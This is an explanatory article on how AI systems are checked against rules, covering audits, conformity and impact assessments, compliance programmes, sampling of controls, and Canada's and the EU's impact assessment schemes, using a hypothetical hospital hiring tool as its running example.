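# Assessing and implementing AI governance: audits, impact assessments and compliance in practice

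## What does checking an AI system against the rules involve?

AI governance consists of the laws, technical standards, contracts and company policies that set requirements for AI systems and the organisations behind them. Some requirements apply to the system itself, such as a limit on how far its results may differ between men and women. Others apply to the organisation's conduct, such as keeping records, testing before release and telling people when software helped make a decision about them. Governments, vendors, customers, accountancy firms and researchers use a range of procedures to check whether these requirements are met, most of them older than AI. They often use the same word for different procedures.

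In a hypothetical example, a software company sells a public hospital in the European Union a tool for ranking job applicants. The tool scores each CV and ranks the applicants, and a recruiter invites people from the top of the list. Tools like this are common. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk system. High-risk systems are the uses and products for which the EU AI Act of 2024 sets its most extensive requirements.

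The Act divides duties between two roles, which the European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines. The software company is the provider, because it develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. The hospital is the deployer, because it uses the system in its own work. The provider knows what data went into the tool and how the scoring works, while the deployer knows how far down the list its recruiters read.

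### From a rule to a consequence

*Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), written for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, describes accountability as a chain. Information about a system supports independent evaluations, which lead to consequences such as liability, regulation or lost customers. Anyone who starts from a legal text must first turn the rule into a testable requirement, because until then it isn't worth collecting information about it. The full chain then runs from rule to testable requirement, evidence, judgement and consequence.

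For the hospital's tool, the rule might be that hiring software must not discriminate. That is too general to test directly, but one testable version uses the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and the tool shortlists 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The rates are 25% and 20%, so the ratio for women is 0.8. The application records are the evidence. Someone must then judge whether 0.8 is acceptable, and someone must have the power to order a change, impose a fine or end the contract if it is not.

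Each link can fail. A rule may become a usable requirement too late, or never. European standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards for how providers could meet the high-risk requirements, and member states were late in appointing the supervisory authorities. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, gave these delays as the reason for moving the high-risk duties for uses such as recruitment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* that the new date is fixed whether or not the standards are ready.

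Problems with evidence are harder to notice, and usually arise because someone tested the wrong thing. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on AI audits that consider how a whole system fits together, not just the model. Even in this selected group, many equated model performance with system performance. One audit, presented as covering systems that classify melanoma, measured only the models. The hospital could make the same mistake by accepting a vendor's test of the scoring model on old CVs, with no data on what happens when a busy recruiter reads only the first ten names.

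The judgement depends on who makes it and by what method. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, found that most proposed policies offered little guidance on auditors' qualifications, procedures or quality control. They work at an audit firm, BABL AI, which gives them an interest in the matter but also experience of doing such audits. Without agreed procedures, two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same ratio of 0.8 and both be within the rules. Fewer than half of the documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed used the word "auditor", and those that did mostly left out the auditor's position and qualifications.

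Finally, a sound judgement may have no effect unless a regulator, a court or a customer acts on it. NTIA's *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024) states that "Disclosure alone does not make an AI actor accountable". Often these parties never learn of the judgement, because most audit work goes unpublished, frequently under confidentiality agreements, according to Lam and colleagues. In other cases, the body that should act does not exist yet. The EU's market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that check products already on sale, gained their enforcement powers under the AI Act on 2 August 2026, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) observed that enforcement can start only when a member state has set its authority up.

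### Five kinds of check

In an impact assessment, an organisation forecasts whom a system may harm and how badly before the system goes into use, and sets out what it will do about those harms. The UK government's list of techniques, which the law firm Burges Salmon summarised in *AI assurance portfolio of techniques published by CDEI*, separates this from impact evaluation, which examines the system's effects once it is running. An impact assessment produces a prioritised list of risks rather than a pass or fail, which is one reason Lam and colleagues decline to call it an audit.

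In the AI Act, conformity assessment is the procedure by which a provider shows, before sale, that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The provider then puts the CE marking on the product, the same mark that European toys carry. The term is broader in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary of the two main international standards organisations, where it covers any demonstration that something fulfils specified requirements.

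An audit is an examination against stated criteria that ends in a reported judgement. ISO/IEC and Lam and colleagues agree that the criteria have to exist before the audit begins. Writing on AI uses the word much more broadly, to include journalists' experiments on systems they cannot see inside and reviews by a company's own staff. Some researchers use it more narrowly. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) keeps "audit" for examinations of the technology and uses "assurance" for work that also covers the process behind it.

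Certification is a statement by a third party that requirements have been met. A company that makes such a statement about itself issues a declaration. A body that vouches for the certifier's competence grants accreditation. Buyers can easily misread what a certificate covers. ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a paper on AI in physical systems such as robotaxis, points out that conformity with it does not certify the safety or security of the system in use.

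Standards bodies use "inspection" for any technical examination of an object. In regulation, it means an examination by a public authority with legal powers, which is the sense that matters for enforcement. The 2026 amendment gives the AI Office, the European Commission's own AI regulator, the power to enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms when it inspects companies under its supervision. An auditor has no such powers and sees only what the client agrees to show.

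| Check | Who does it | When | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Usually the deployer, sometimes the provider | Before first use, with updates when the facts change | The organisation itself, and a regulator or the public where a law says so |
| Conformity assessment | The provider, in some cases with an outside body | Before sale | Buyers see the CE marking; authorities can see the technical file |
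| Audit | The organisation, its customer or an outside body | At any stage, from planning to retirement | Whoever commissioned it, and the public only where a law or contract says so |
| Certification | An outside body | After that body's assessment, with repeat checks to keep the certificate valid | The holder, who can show the certificate to customers |
| Inspection | A regulator | Mostly after sale, on the regulator's initiative or after a complaint | The regulator and the company, and the public if the regulator publishes a decision |

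### First-, second- and third-party audits

In a first-party audit, an organisation audits itself. In a second-party audit, a customer audits its supplier, and in a third-party audit, an independent outside body does the audit. The ISO/IEC scheme classifies audits by who controls them and what interest that party has, so a consultant who runs an internal audit under the company's direction is still doing a first-party audit.

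Research on AI audits often uses the same labels to mean different things. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) defines a second-party auditor as a contractor whom the developer pays, and counts only someone with no contract with the developer as a third party. An accountancy firm that the hospital's vendor hires could therefore be a third party in one document and a second party in another. These definitions reflect a disagreement about whether an auditor can take the company's money and remain independent. Lam and colleagues consider payment acceptable if there are strict safeguards against conflicts of interest.

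People outside a company tend to have less reason to trust its internal auditors' verdicts, but those auditors usually have a better view of the system because they can read the company's documents and data. External auditors may have to rely on public information, as *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) noted of audits of online platforms.

### What the checks borrow from older fields

The idea that an outsider can check an organisation's claims against published standards, so that strangers can rely on them, comes from financial audit. Lam and colleagues modelled their proposed "criterion audit" on financial audit, with public criteria, accredited auditors and at least partial publication of results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the leading AI developers, draws on the practice of stating how much confidence an audit can give, which other industries describe as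 "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. AI auditing also inherits two problems from financial audit. The audited company normally pays the auditor, and once the public relies on auditors instead of companies, somebody has to check the auditors, which the accounting scholar Michael Power called the "regress of mistrust".

The impact assessment comes from environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 made federal agencies write down the likely effects of a major project before going ahead with it, but did not require them to choose the least harmful option. Many AI impact assessments likewise require an organisation to examine a system's likely effects but let it decide what to do about them.

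The AI Act takes CE marking, conformity assessment and market surveillance authorities from product safety law, and the ISO/IEC vocabulary grew out of terms for certifying traditional manufactured goods. This causes some problems when the product is an AI system. A kettle that passes its tests will be much the same in three years, whereas a provider can update a ranking tool every month, and the applicants it scores may be very different from those in the test data. The AI Act partly addresses this by adding duties after sale, including continuous monitoring, as *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes.

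AI auditing has so far adopted more of the language of these fields than of their discipline. According to Davis and colleagues, aerospace certification relies on independent external auditors, a traceable process under a recognised standard, and tests at the same level as the fault, so a system-level fault requires a test of the whole system. AI audits often lack these conditions. Checks can fail even when the conditions are met. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and one contributing cause was a control software update that went into service without adequate review.

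### Which check falls on whom at the hospital

Once the high-risk duties apply, the vendor of the CV-ranking tool must carry out a conformity assessment. It does this through internal control, which means that it assesses its own product, and no outsider has to examine the tool before the hospital buys it. Among the stand-alone uses that the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems currently involve a notified body, which is an outside assessor that a member state has designated.

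The hospital, as a public body, must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before first use. The European Commission's text of *Article 27* sets out six contents:

- the hiring process in which the hospital will use the tool
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the tool is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- the arrangements for human oversight
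- what the hospital will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain

The hospital then sends the results to the market surveillance authority. A private hospital that provides a public service would probably have to do the same assessment, since the European Commission's text of *Recital 96* lists healthcare among such services. An ordinary private company that bought the same tool to hire sales staff would not have to do one.

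Data protection law may require a separate assessment of risks to personal data. The FRIA also covers rights such as access to justice and good administration, as the law firm Freshfields explains. Since the July 2026 amendment, the hospital may cross-refer between the two documents instead of repeating the content. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, it must also inform the affected workers and their representatives before it starts using the tool, and tell applicants that a high-risk system plays a part in decisions about them.

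The national market surveillance authority is normally responsible for inspection. If the vendor had also built the general-purpose AI model underlying the tool, the AI Office would supervise the vendor, and the national authority would still supervise the hospital. Audits and certificates are optional. The hospital could write a right to audit into the purchase contract, or the vendor could pay for a certificate to reassure buyers. By contrast, a New York City law requires an independent bias audit of hiring tools like this one.

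### Three meanings of "gap"

Critics of AI rules often speak of a gap between the rules and what happens in practice, a term that covers three different failures. The hospital could commit any of them, or cause harm without doing so.

The personnel department might break the rule by switching the tool on in January 2028 without writing a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The remedy is enforcement, and this failure is the easiest to establish because an authority that knows who uses such tools can ask for the FRIA and find that there isn't one.

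Or the hospital might follow the rule only on paper. Someone fills in the template in an afternoon, copies the risk section from the vendor's brochure and writes that a recruiter reviews every ranking, when no recruiter has the time. The authority receives a complete form, and the hospital counts as compliant in any tally of completed assessments. To find the failure, someone has to compare the form with what the hospital does, through interviews, system logs or a visit. Lam and colleagues mostly favour audits in which the auditor reviews evidence the company prepared, which is efficient and keeps the auditor from evaluating its own tests. They concede that direct testing may guard better against rubber-stamping.

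In the remaining case, everyone does honest work but the tool still causes harm. The vendor's tests show nearly equal selection rates for men and women and across ethnic groups. The hospital's assessment is careful, and its recruiters do read the rankings. But the tool gives lower rankings to people with long breaks in employment, such as those who have been ill or have cared for a relative, and none of the tests covered this. A fine would achieve nothing because the hospital followed the rule, so the requirement itself has to change.

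Of the three failures, the first tends to start where consequences are weak, the second in the evidence and the judgement, and the third where somebody turned a broad rule into a narrow test. A remedy for one can make another worse. For example, if a regulator responds to hollow assessments by raising the fines for missing ones, it will mostly receive more hollow assessments.

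## How does an organisation turn an AI policy into daily practice?

Suppose the hospital that bought the CV-ranking tool has an AI policy that requires a person to review every applicant before rejection. To put that into practice, somebody has to find out which of the hospital's systems reject applicants, get recruiters to do the reviews, give them enough time, and keep records that a colleague could check. Routines like these make up a compliance programme.

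The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is one plan for such a programme. NIST is now revising it. The framework divides the work into four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and accountability. In Map, an organisation establishes what a system is for and whom it may affect. In Measure, it tests and tracks the risks, and Manage covers the decisions and repairs that follow. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the functions into 72 outcomes, which NIST does not intend as a checklist or a fixed sequence. ISO/IEC 42001 covers similar topics, and outside bodies can certify organisations against it.

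### Govern: the inventory, the owner and the supplier

The programme starts with an inventory, because later steps can only cover systems that have been listed. An entry for the CV tool would give its supplier, version, purpose, data, the people it affects and the person responsible for it. Purchase records will show the tools that the hospital knowingly bought, but not an AI feature added by a payroll software update or a chatbot that a recruiter uses in a browser to summarise CVs. To find those, someone also has to ask the departments and look at network traffic.

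Each system then needs a named owner with the authority to switch it off. NIST's outcomes include documented roles and executives who take responsibility for decisions about risk. For the CV tool, the head of recruitment is a better choice than the IT department, which can keep the software running but has no say over how recruiters use it.

Internal auditors describe the wider division of labour as "three lines". *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) describes the current version, which the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) revised in July 2026. The first line is the managers and staff who run an activity and own its risks, here the recruiters and their head. The second line is specialists in risk, compliance or data protection, who advise, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which examines the work of both and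 reports to the board, so that managers cannot easily suppress its findings.

The separation matters because people are poor judges of their own work. Recruiters who like the tool have a reason to find it acceptable, and a compliance officer who designed the review procedure has a reason to think it works. A small hospital may not have enough staff for three separate groups. According to the IIA's *Statements of Position*, a chief audit executive who takes on second-line duties needs safeguards to protect the audit function's independence. One safeguard is to have someone else audit the parts the executive designed. Even a fully separate third line is part of the organisation, so its audits are still first-party audits.

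NIST's Govern function also covers suppliers. Much of the evidence belongs to the vendor, and the hospital has the most bargaining power before it signs. A useful contract would require the vendor to share test results for different groups of applicants, give notice before changing the model, provide access to logs, allow audits and help when something goes wrong. Govern also includes contingency plans for failures in high-risk third-party systems. At the hospital, that could mean making sure recruiters can still process applications by hand.

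### Map: sorting by risk and approving before use

A large organisation may have hundreds of AI systems and cannot examine them all closely, so it sorts them by risk. The OCC (2026), the US regulator of national banks, issued a framework for bank examiners in November that suggests judging risk by the consequences of failure, the system's autonomy and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication is a bad guide. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. The framework creates no enforceable requirements, but the same reasoning applies outside banking. The hospital would put the CV tool in its top tier and a program that tidies up meeting notes near the bottom, unless the meetings are about patients.

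For a top-tier system, the second line then gathers information on the intended use, the people affected, the limits of what the system can do, and how human oversight is supposed to work. It can record this in an impact assessment. NIST expects this work to support an initial decision about whether to go ahead.

Approval before use works best when a practical obstacle enforces it. For example, if the IT department issues no accounts for a tool until the tool has an approval number, a busy manager cannot skip the step by accident. The approval should also name the version and the purpose. Otherwise, a tool approved in 2028 to rank nurses' applications could be used in 2030 to rank candidates for redundancy without any further decision.

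### Measure and Manage: tests, logs, alarms and incidents

Under Measure, the hospital tests the tool before use and at intervals afterwards, in conditions close to real recruitment. NIST recommends involving independent assessors, or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, and documenting the risks that the organisation will not or cannot measure. Such a record would have helped with the applicants with career breaks, whom the vendor's tests left out. A line reading "effect on people with employment gaps: not tested" would at least have given the person approving the tool something to ask about.

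The hospital has to decide early what to log, because it can't recover data the software never recorded. For each applicant, a useful log includes the tool's version and score, what the recruiter saw, when the recruiter opened the CV, the decision, the reason for it, and any later change.

Monitoring under Manage means specifying what action a measurement requires. A chart of monthly impact ratios is of little use if nobody has to respond to it. The hospital might decide that the owner must investigate within five working days if the ratio falls below 0.8, and that a second low month triggers suspension of the tool. Somebody must have the authority and the technical means to carry out these steps. NIST also includes retiring systems, which matters for a tool that holds thousands of old CVs.

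An incident might start with a complaint from a rejected nurse. Someone then has to record it, decide whether to suspend the tool, find the cause, contact other applicants the same fault may have affected, and reopen their cases. The hospital and the vendor may each assume the other will do this. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. One task it left for future work was clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users, so for now a contract has to settle them.

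### A well-designed control may still not operate

In auditing, a control is a routine meant to prevent or catch a failure, such as the promised review of every rejected applicant. Auditors ask whether the control would work if people followed it (design effectiveness) and whether people did follow it throughout the period (operating effectiveness). PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing companies' internal controls over financial reporting, has auditors test the two separately.

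The hospital's review could fail because of its design. Even conscientious recruiters have nothing to review if they see only a name and a score. The review could also fail if only the head of recruitment can reverse a rejection, or if the software requires a written reason for disagreeing with the tool but not for agreeing. A well-designed review could still fail in operation if recruiters have the full CV and the power to overrule the tool, but clear 400 rejections in one Friday afternoon.

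An auditor can learn a fair amount from a policy document and an interview about how controls are designed, but very little about how they operate. Open Exam Prep's accountancy study guide *4.2 Internal Control Design and Operating Effectiveness* teaches trainees that asking staff is not enough. Auditors get stronger evidence by inspecting records, watching the work and repeating the task to see whether the result is the same.

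### Testing the promise to review every rejected applicant

The auditor would begin by following one application from arrival to rejection, to find out what the recruiter sees and can change. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the distinction between a human "in the loop", who reviews and approves an output before anyone acts on it, and a human "on the loop", who monitors the system with "authority and practical ability to intervene". The hospital has promised a human in the loop, so a weekly look at a dashboard would not be enough.

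The next step is to check whether recruiters have enough time for the reviews. If the hospital rejects 2,400 applicants a year and a fair reading of a CV takes three minutes, the reviews need 120 hours. If the rota allows 20 hours, recruiters have 30 seconds per person, and the auditor can report that the review time is inadequate before opening a log.

The auditor then draws a random sample of rejected applicants. It has to come from the full list of rejections, because a list of completed reviews leaves out the cases that nobody reviewed. The auditor can calculate the following for the sampled cases and, where the software allows it, for the whole year.

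| Measure | How to get it from the logs | What suggests nominal review |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of rejected applicants whose CV a recruiter opened before the rejection went out | Rejections with no opening, or with one only afterwards |
| Time spent | Time from opening the CV to the decision | Many decisions within seconds, or dozens with the same timestamp |
| Share overturned | Rejections that the recruiter reversed, divided by all those reviewed | Almost none in hundreds of cases, including those near the cut-off |
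| Differences between recruiters | Share overturned by each recruiter for similar vacancies | One recruiter reverses 8%, another none |
| Reasons given | Text in the decision field | The same sentence in every record |

Missing reviews clearly breach the policy, but the other measures can have innocent explanations. A recruiter can properly take five seconds to reject an applicant for a surgeon's post who has no medical degree, and a CV left open over lunch will be recorded as an hour-long review. A low share of overturned decisions is the most ambiguous measure, since it could mean that recruiters defer to the tool or that the tool is usually right.

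An auditor can test these explanations by having the CVs reviewed again. The auditor mixes 100 rejected CVs with shortlisted ones, removes the scores and asks experienced recruiters to judge them afresh. If the recruiters would have invited 12 of the 100, and the original reviewers reversed none of those 12 rejections, the review is missing cases that a person reading the CV would catch. If they would have invited only one, the low figure looks harmless. The hospital should set its thresholds before anyone sees the results, because it is tempting to excuse a poor result afterwards.

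### How much can 60 clean cases show?

Suppose the auditor checks 60 randomly chosen rejections and finds that a recruiter opened the CV in time in all of them. The sample supports a weaker claim than "the control works".

Let *p* be the true share of rejections without a proper review. The chance that one random case is clean is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all 60 are clean is (1 − *p*)^60. The auditor looks for the highest *p* that would still produce a clean sample at least 5% of the time:

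(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

With 95% confidence, then, the failure rate is no higher than about 5%. Among 2,400 rejected applicants, there could still be nearly 120 whose CV nobody read. When a sample has no failures, dividing three by the number of cases gives the approximate limit, here 3/60 or 5%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 cases with no failures. A single failure among the 60 would raise the limit from 5% to nearly 8%.

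The total number of cases hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. A sample of 60 supports almost the same conclusion whether it comes from 2,400 cases or 240,000, so a rule such as "check 1% of decisions" gives far too little evidence in a small organisation and perhaps more than necessary in a huge one. Auditors also adjust the sample to what they expect to find. GAO/PCIE's *Financial Audit Manual* (2001), written for US government auditors, bases the extent of sampling on the auditor's first assessment of the control and the number of failures expected.

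The calculation holds only if the sample is random and the auditor judges each case correctly. Sixty files from a quiet February are weak evidence about September, when the newly qualified nurses apply. If the auditor checked only that someone opened each CV, the 5% limit applies only to the share of CVs left unopened, and careless reading could be much more common.

### Where programmes break down

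*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on company practice. It reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who work on AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and 28 used surveys, with an average of 201. The review found that practitioners now know more about responsible AI, the work has become more routine, and more companies use toolkits, guidelines and documentation. But many practitioners still lack training, expertise and support from their organisation, and the tools often do not suit the product or the stage of work.

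Several of the reviewers work at Microsoft. The evidence is also skewed towards Western countries, as about 80% of the studies included participants from the United States and only nine included anyone from Asia. A more serious limitation is that only three studies observed people at work (contextual inquiry) and only two ran controlled experiments. Most of what researchers know about company programmes therefore comes from employees' own accounts, which an auditor would not accept as proof that a control operates.

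Figures on unlisted systems are weaker. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) cites several while arguing for its own enforcement system. The US Government Accountability Office examined the AI inventories of 20 federal agencies and found comprehensive data for each use in only 5. For companies, the paper relies on a survey of 602 organisations in 16 countries, conducted by the Ponemon Institute for IBM. Among those that had suffered a data breach, 68% had no AI governance policy, and incidents involving "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff use without approval, rose from 20% to 43% in a year. IBM sells security products, and organisations with a breach are probably worse governed than average, so these numbers are not a reliable guide to companies in general.

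Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi quote a report by the audit firm Schellman in which 42% of organisations gave authority over AI governance to a single role, often one without the power to halt a deployment. They give no sample size, so the figure shows little more than that a named owner may lack power. They also describe *Mobley v. Workday*, a US lawsuit alleging that applicant-screening tools discriminated by age, race and disability. In their account, Workday argued that it only provided software, while employers assumed it was handling compliance. A hospital and its vendor could easily end up in the same position.

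Buyers often depend on what vendors choose to disclose. In the GovAI Coalition, a network of US public agencies, vendors fill in AI FactSheets about their own products. A FactSheet can help a buyer ask better questions, but someone still has to test the vendor's answers. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) interviewed people from vendors and government agencies about writing and using these forms. The sample probably leans towards committed participants, because the researchers began with people who were often and publicly active in the coalition.

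### Can software do the checking?

Some engineers want to turn legal requirements into automatic tests, because people forget and audits come months apart. Paul and Nandy (2026) wrote 43 such tests in *Governance-as-Code*, covering the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and for marking AI-generated content. Some run before developers release a new version, some determine whether the release can go ahead, and others run while the system is in use. Each test produces a record naming the article of the Act it concerns.

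One test compares a digital fingerprint of the documents a chatbot consults with the fingerprint from the last risk assessment. If the documents have changed, the test fails until someone reassesses the system. Another test sends the chatbot the same question many times while varying the customer's apparent age, income, region or gender, and compares eight features of the answers, such as how strongly they recommend a course of action.

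Some requirements are too vague to test until somebody picks a number. The Act demands "appropriate levels" of robustness, for example. Paul and Nandy calculate the pass mark as

pass mark = max(floor, claimed level − tolerated drop)

The floor comes from a published benchmark or standard, and the claimed level comes from the provider's technical documentation. If a provider claims that its system resists 95% of attacks, with a tolerated drop of 3 points, and the floor is 85%, the system must resist at least 92%. People still choose this minimum, but the software records all three inputs so that others can see them and an assessor can dispute them.

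Paul and Nandy tried the tests on two company systems, a financial advice chatbot that answered 12,000 queries a day and a generator of marketing text, and compared the results with a manual audit by lawyers and engineers. The manual audit found eight problems in the chatbot and four in the generator, and the automated tests found the same twelve. For the chatbot, the automated tests took 18 hours of labour and the manual audit took 72. People spent 14 of the 18 hours reviewing what the tests had flagged, so the tests saved time on collecting evidence but still required human judgement.

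One of the eight problems was that the company rebuilt the chatbot's document collection every week without reassessing the risks. Over three rebuilds, the rate of invented answers on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. Another was that a contractor with no documented quality process had supplied a third of the examples used to train the chatbot for the job. The company's FactSheet for the chatbot described its design and its performance at launch, but revealed none of the eight problems.

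In another finding, the software flagged that staff were checking only 50 of the 12,000 daily answers (0.4%), which it rated as far too few to detect a 5% deviation in quality with 95% confidence. If this means detecting at least one bad answer when 5% are bad, 50 is only slightly too few, because a random sample of that size would include a bad answer about 92% of the time, and 59 would be enough for 95%. Measuring a five-point change in average quality would take a larger sample. Because an automated test can precisely calculate the wrong quantity, someone has to read its formula to check what it measures.

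Two systems are very little evidence. Even with a random sample of problems, finding all twelve would be compatible with the software missing about 22% of such problems, and these twelve were not a random sample because they came from two companies' products. The manual audit served as the answer key, so the comparison would not include a problem that both methods missed. Both systems had problems, so we don't know how the tests would treat a compliant one. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that their "failures" depend on their own reading of the Act. The tests also do not cover organisational duties such as quality management, and they depend on someone having already decided correctly whether the system is high-risk.

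## How does an algorithmic impact assessment work?

Canada and the European Union both require some organisations to forecast the harms of an AI system before they use it, but their impact assessments work differently. Canadian federal departments answer a questionnaire that produces a single score, which determines the safeguards they need. In the EU's fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), the organisation using the system describes the risks to people's rights and how it will handle them, without calculating an overall score.

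### How Canada turns answers into a score

Since April 2020, Canadian departments have had to use the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* to assess new automated decision systems. They must do so whether the software decides alone or only gives an official a score or a summary. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists CV-screening tools among its examples, so a federal department that bought the hospital's CV-ranking tool would have to assess it. Departments must also assess a system that sorts benefit claims by criteria a machine worked out, but not one that sorts them by age under a rule in legislation.

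The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the measures that reduce risk. Riskier answers get more points. The table shows the six risk areas, and its last column uses an invented system for sorting benefit claims as an example.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Invented benefits system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 5 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 5 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 3 |
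| Decision | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 13 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 15 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 42 |

Dividing the points by 169 gives a percentage. Up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high), and 76% or more is Level IV (very high). The benefits system has 42 points, or 24.9%, so it falls in Level I.

The mitigation answers have their own total, with a maximum of 77 points. Consultation accounts for 10 of these, and data quality, procedural fairness and privacy for the other 67. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, in practice 62, gets 15% off its risk points. With 61 it gets nothing off:

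score = 0.85 × risk points, if mitigation points ≥ 62

score = risk points, if mitigation points ≤ 61

Departments complete the questionnaire when they begin designing a system and again before launch, and they publish the second result on the government's open data site. They must also review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

### What each level requires

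The duties below follow the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The government proposed this wording before it amended the directive in June 2025, so the adopted text may differ in detail. The numbers of reviewers match those in the government's current *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
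|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Plain-language notice wherever people use the service | Same as Level I | Notice also directs people to the published explanation | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | Published account of how the system works | Also individual reasons with any refusal | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
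| Analysis of effects on different groups | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Human involvement | System may decide alone; staff can override it | Same as Level I | A person makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Approval | Senior official in charge of the programme | Same as Level I | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Unlike Level I, Level II requires an outside expert and gives each refused person a right to reasons. At Level III, the software can no longer make the final decision.

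### How one answer changes the level

One risk question is whether the project is in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation. Suppose the department answers no, then changes its answer to yes after a colleague points out that newspapers have covered benefit errors for years. In older versions of the questionnaire, a yes was worth 3 points. If the weight is the same today, the benefits system would have 45 points, or 26.6%, and move to Level II. The department would then need a peer review, an analysis of effects on different groups, and individual reasons for everyone it refuses.

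With 62 mitigation points, the mitigation discount could reduce the score to 0.85 × 45 = 38.25, or 22.6%, which would return the system to Level I. A department with 61 points therefore has a reason to find one more measure to claim. Claiming it would remove the requirement for peer review, in which an expert would have checked whether the measure exists.

The discount matters more at higher scores. A system with 90 risk points (53%) is in Level III, where a person must make the final decision. The discount lowers its score to 76.5 points (45%), which moves it to Level II, where it may decide alone. Good mitigation might justify that change, but many of the mitigation questions are only about whether a process exists, and a yes earns the same points however well the process works.

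### Two forms for nearly the same system

Real assessments show how much the result depends on the person filling in the form. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine-learning model that sorted a backlog of old unemployment insurance claims awaiting recalculation. The model predicted whether each claim's benefit would rise, fall or stay the same, so the department could close the claims with no predicted change and concentrate on the rest. The model scored 27 points on the form, which put it at Level II.

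Employment and Social Development Canada used a newer version of the questionnaire to assess a model that sorts recalculations into the same three groups for the same purpose. The same official filled in the form, and the model scored 30 points, which put it at Level I. It received more points than in the earlier assessment but a lower level, presumably because the newer version had a higher maximum.

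Some of the answers had also changed. On the first form, the official answered that the project was under intense public scrutiny, and on the second that it was not, which lowered the score by 3 points. The first model was classed as replacing a human decision, which added 3 points, and the second as supporting an officer, which added 2. There may be good reasons for the different automation answer, since the wording of the question had changed and the second project included random manual checks of claims that the model predicted would stay the same. It is harder to see why public scrutiny of unemployment insurance would have disappeared.

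On the second form, the official also gave contradictory answers, saying that the system would connect to other IT systems, which added 4 risk points, and that it had no connection to any other system, which earned 1 mitigation point. The same paragraph about reducing officers' workload appears in six answers, three of which were supposed to explain why the expected impact on people was small.

A peer reviewer might have asked about the model's accuracy. According to the first form, the model identified claims with no change "with an accuracy of 90%", and only about 10% of claims would change. If accuracy means the share of all claims sorted correctly, a program that labelled every claim "no change" would also be about 90% accurate. An expert had to review a Level II system, but a Level I system required no such review. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated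 Decision-Making* as it stood from April 2023, a Level I system also did not require a notice telling claimants about it.

### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act specifies which deployers must write a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), so the duty doesn't depend on a score. It covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and any company that uses a high-risk system to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. Safety components of critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the water supply, are exempt.

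Every deployer must cover the same six points as the hospital, from how it will use the system to how people can complain, and update the assessment when it goes out of date. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier assessment or one from the provider. That saves work, but the provider of the CV-ranking tool doesn't know how much time the hospital's recruiters have, so a copied assessment could miss the main weakness in the hospital's oversight.

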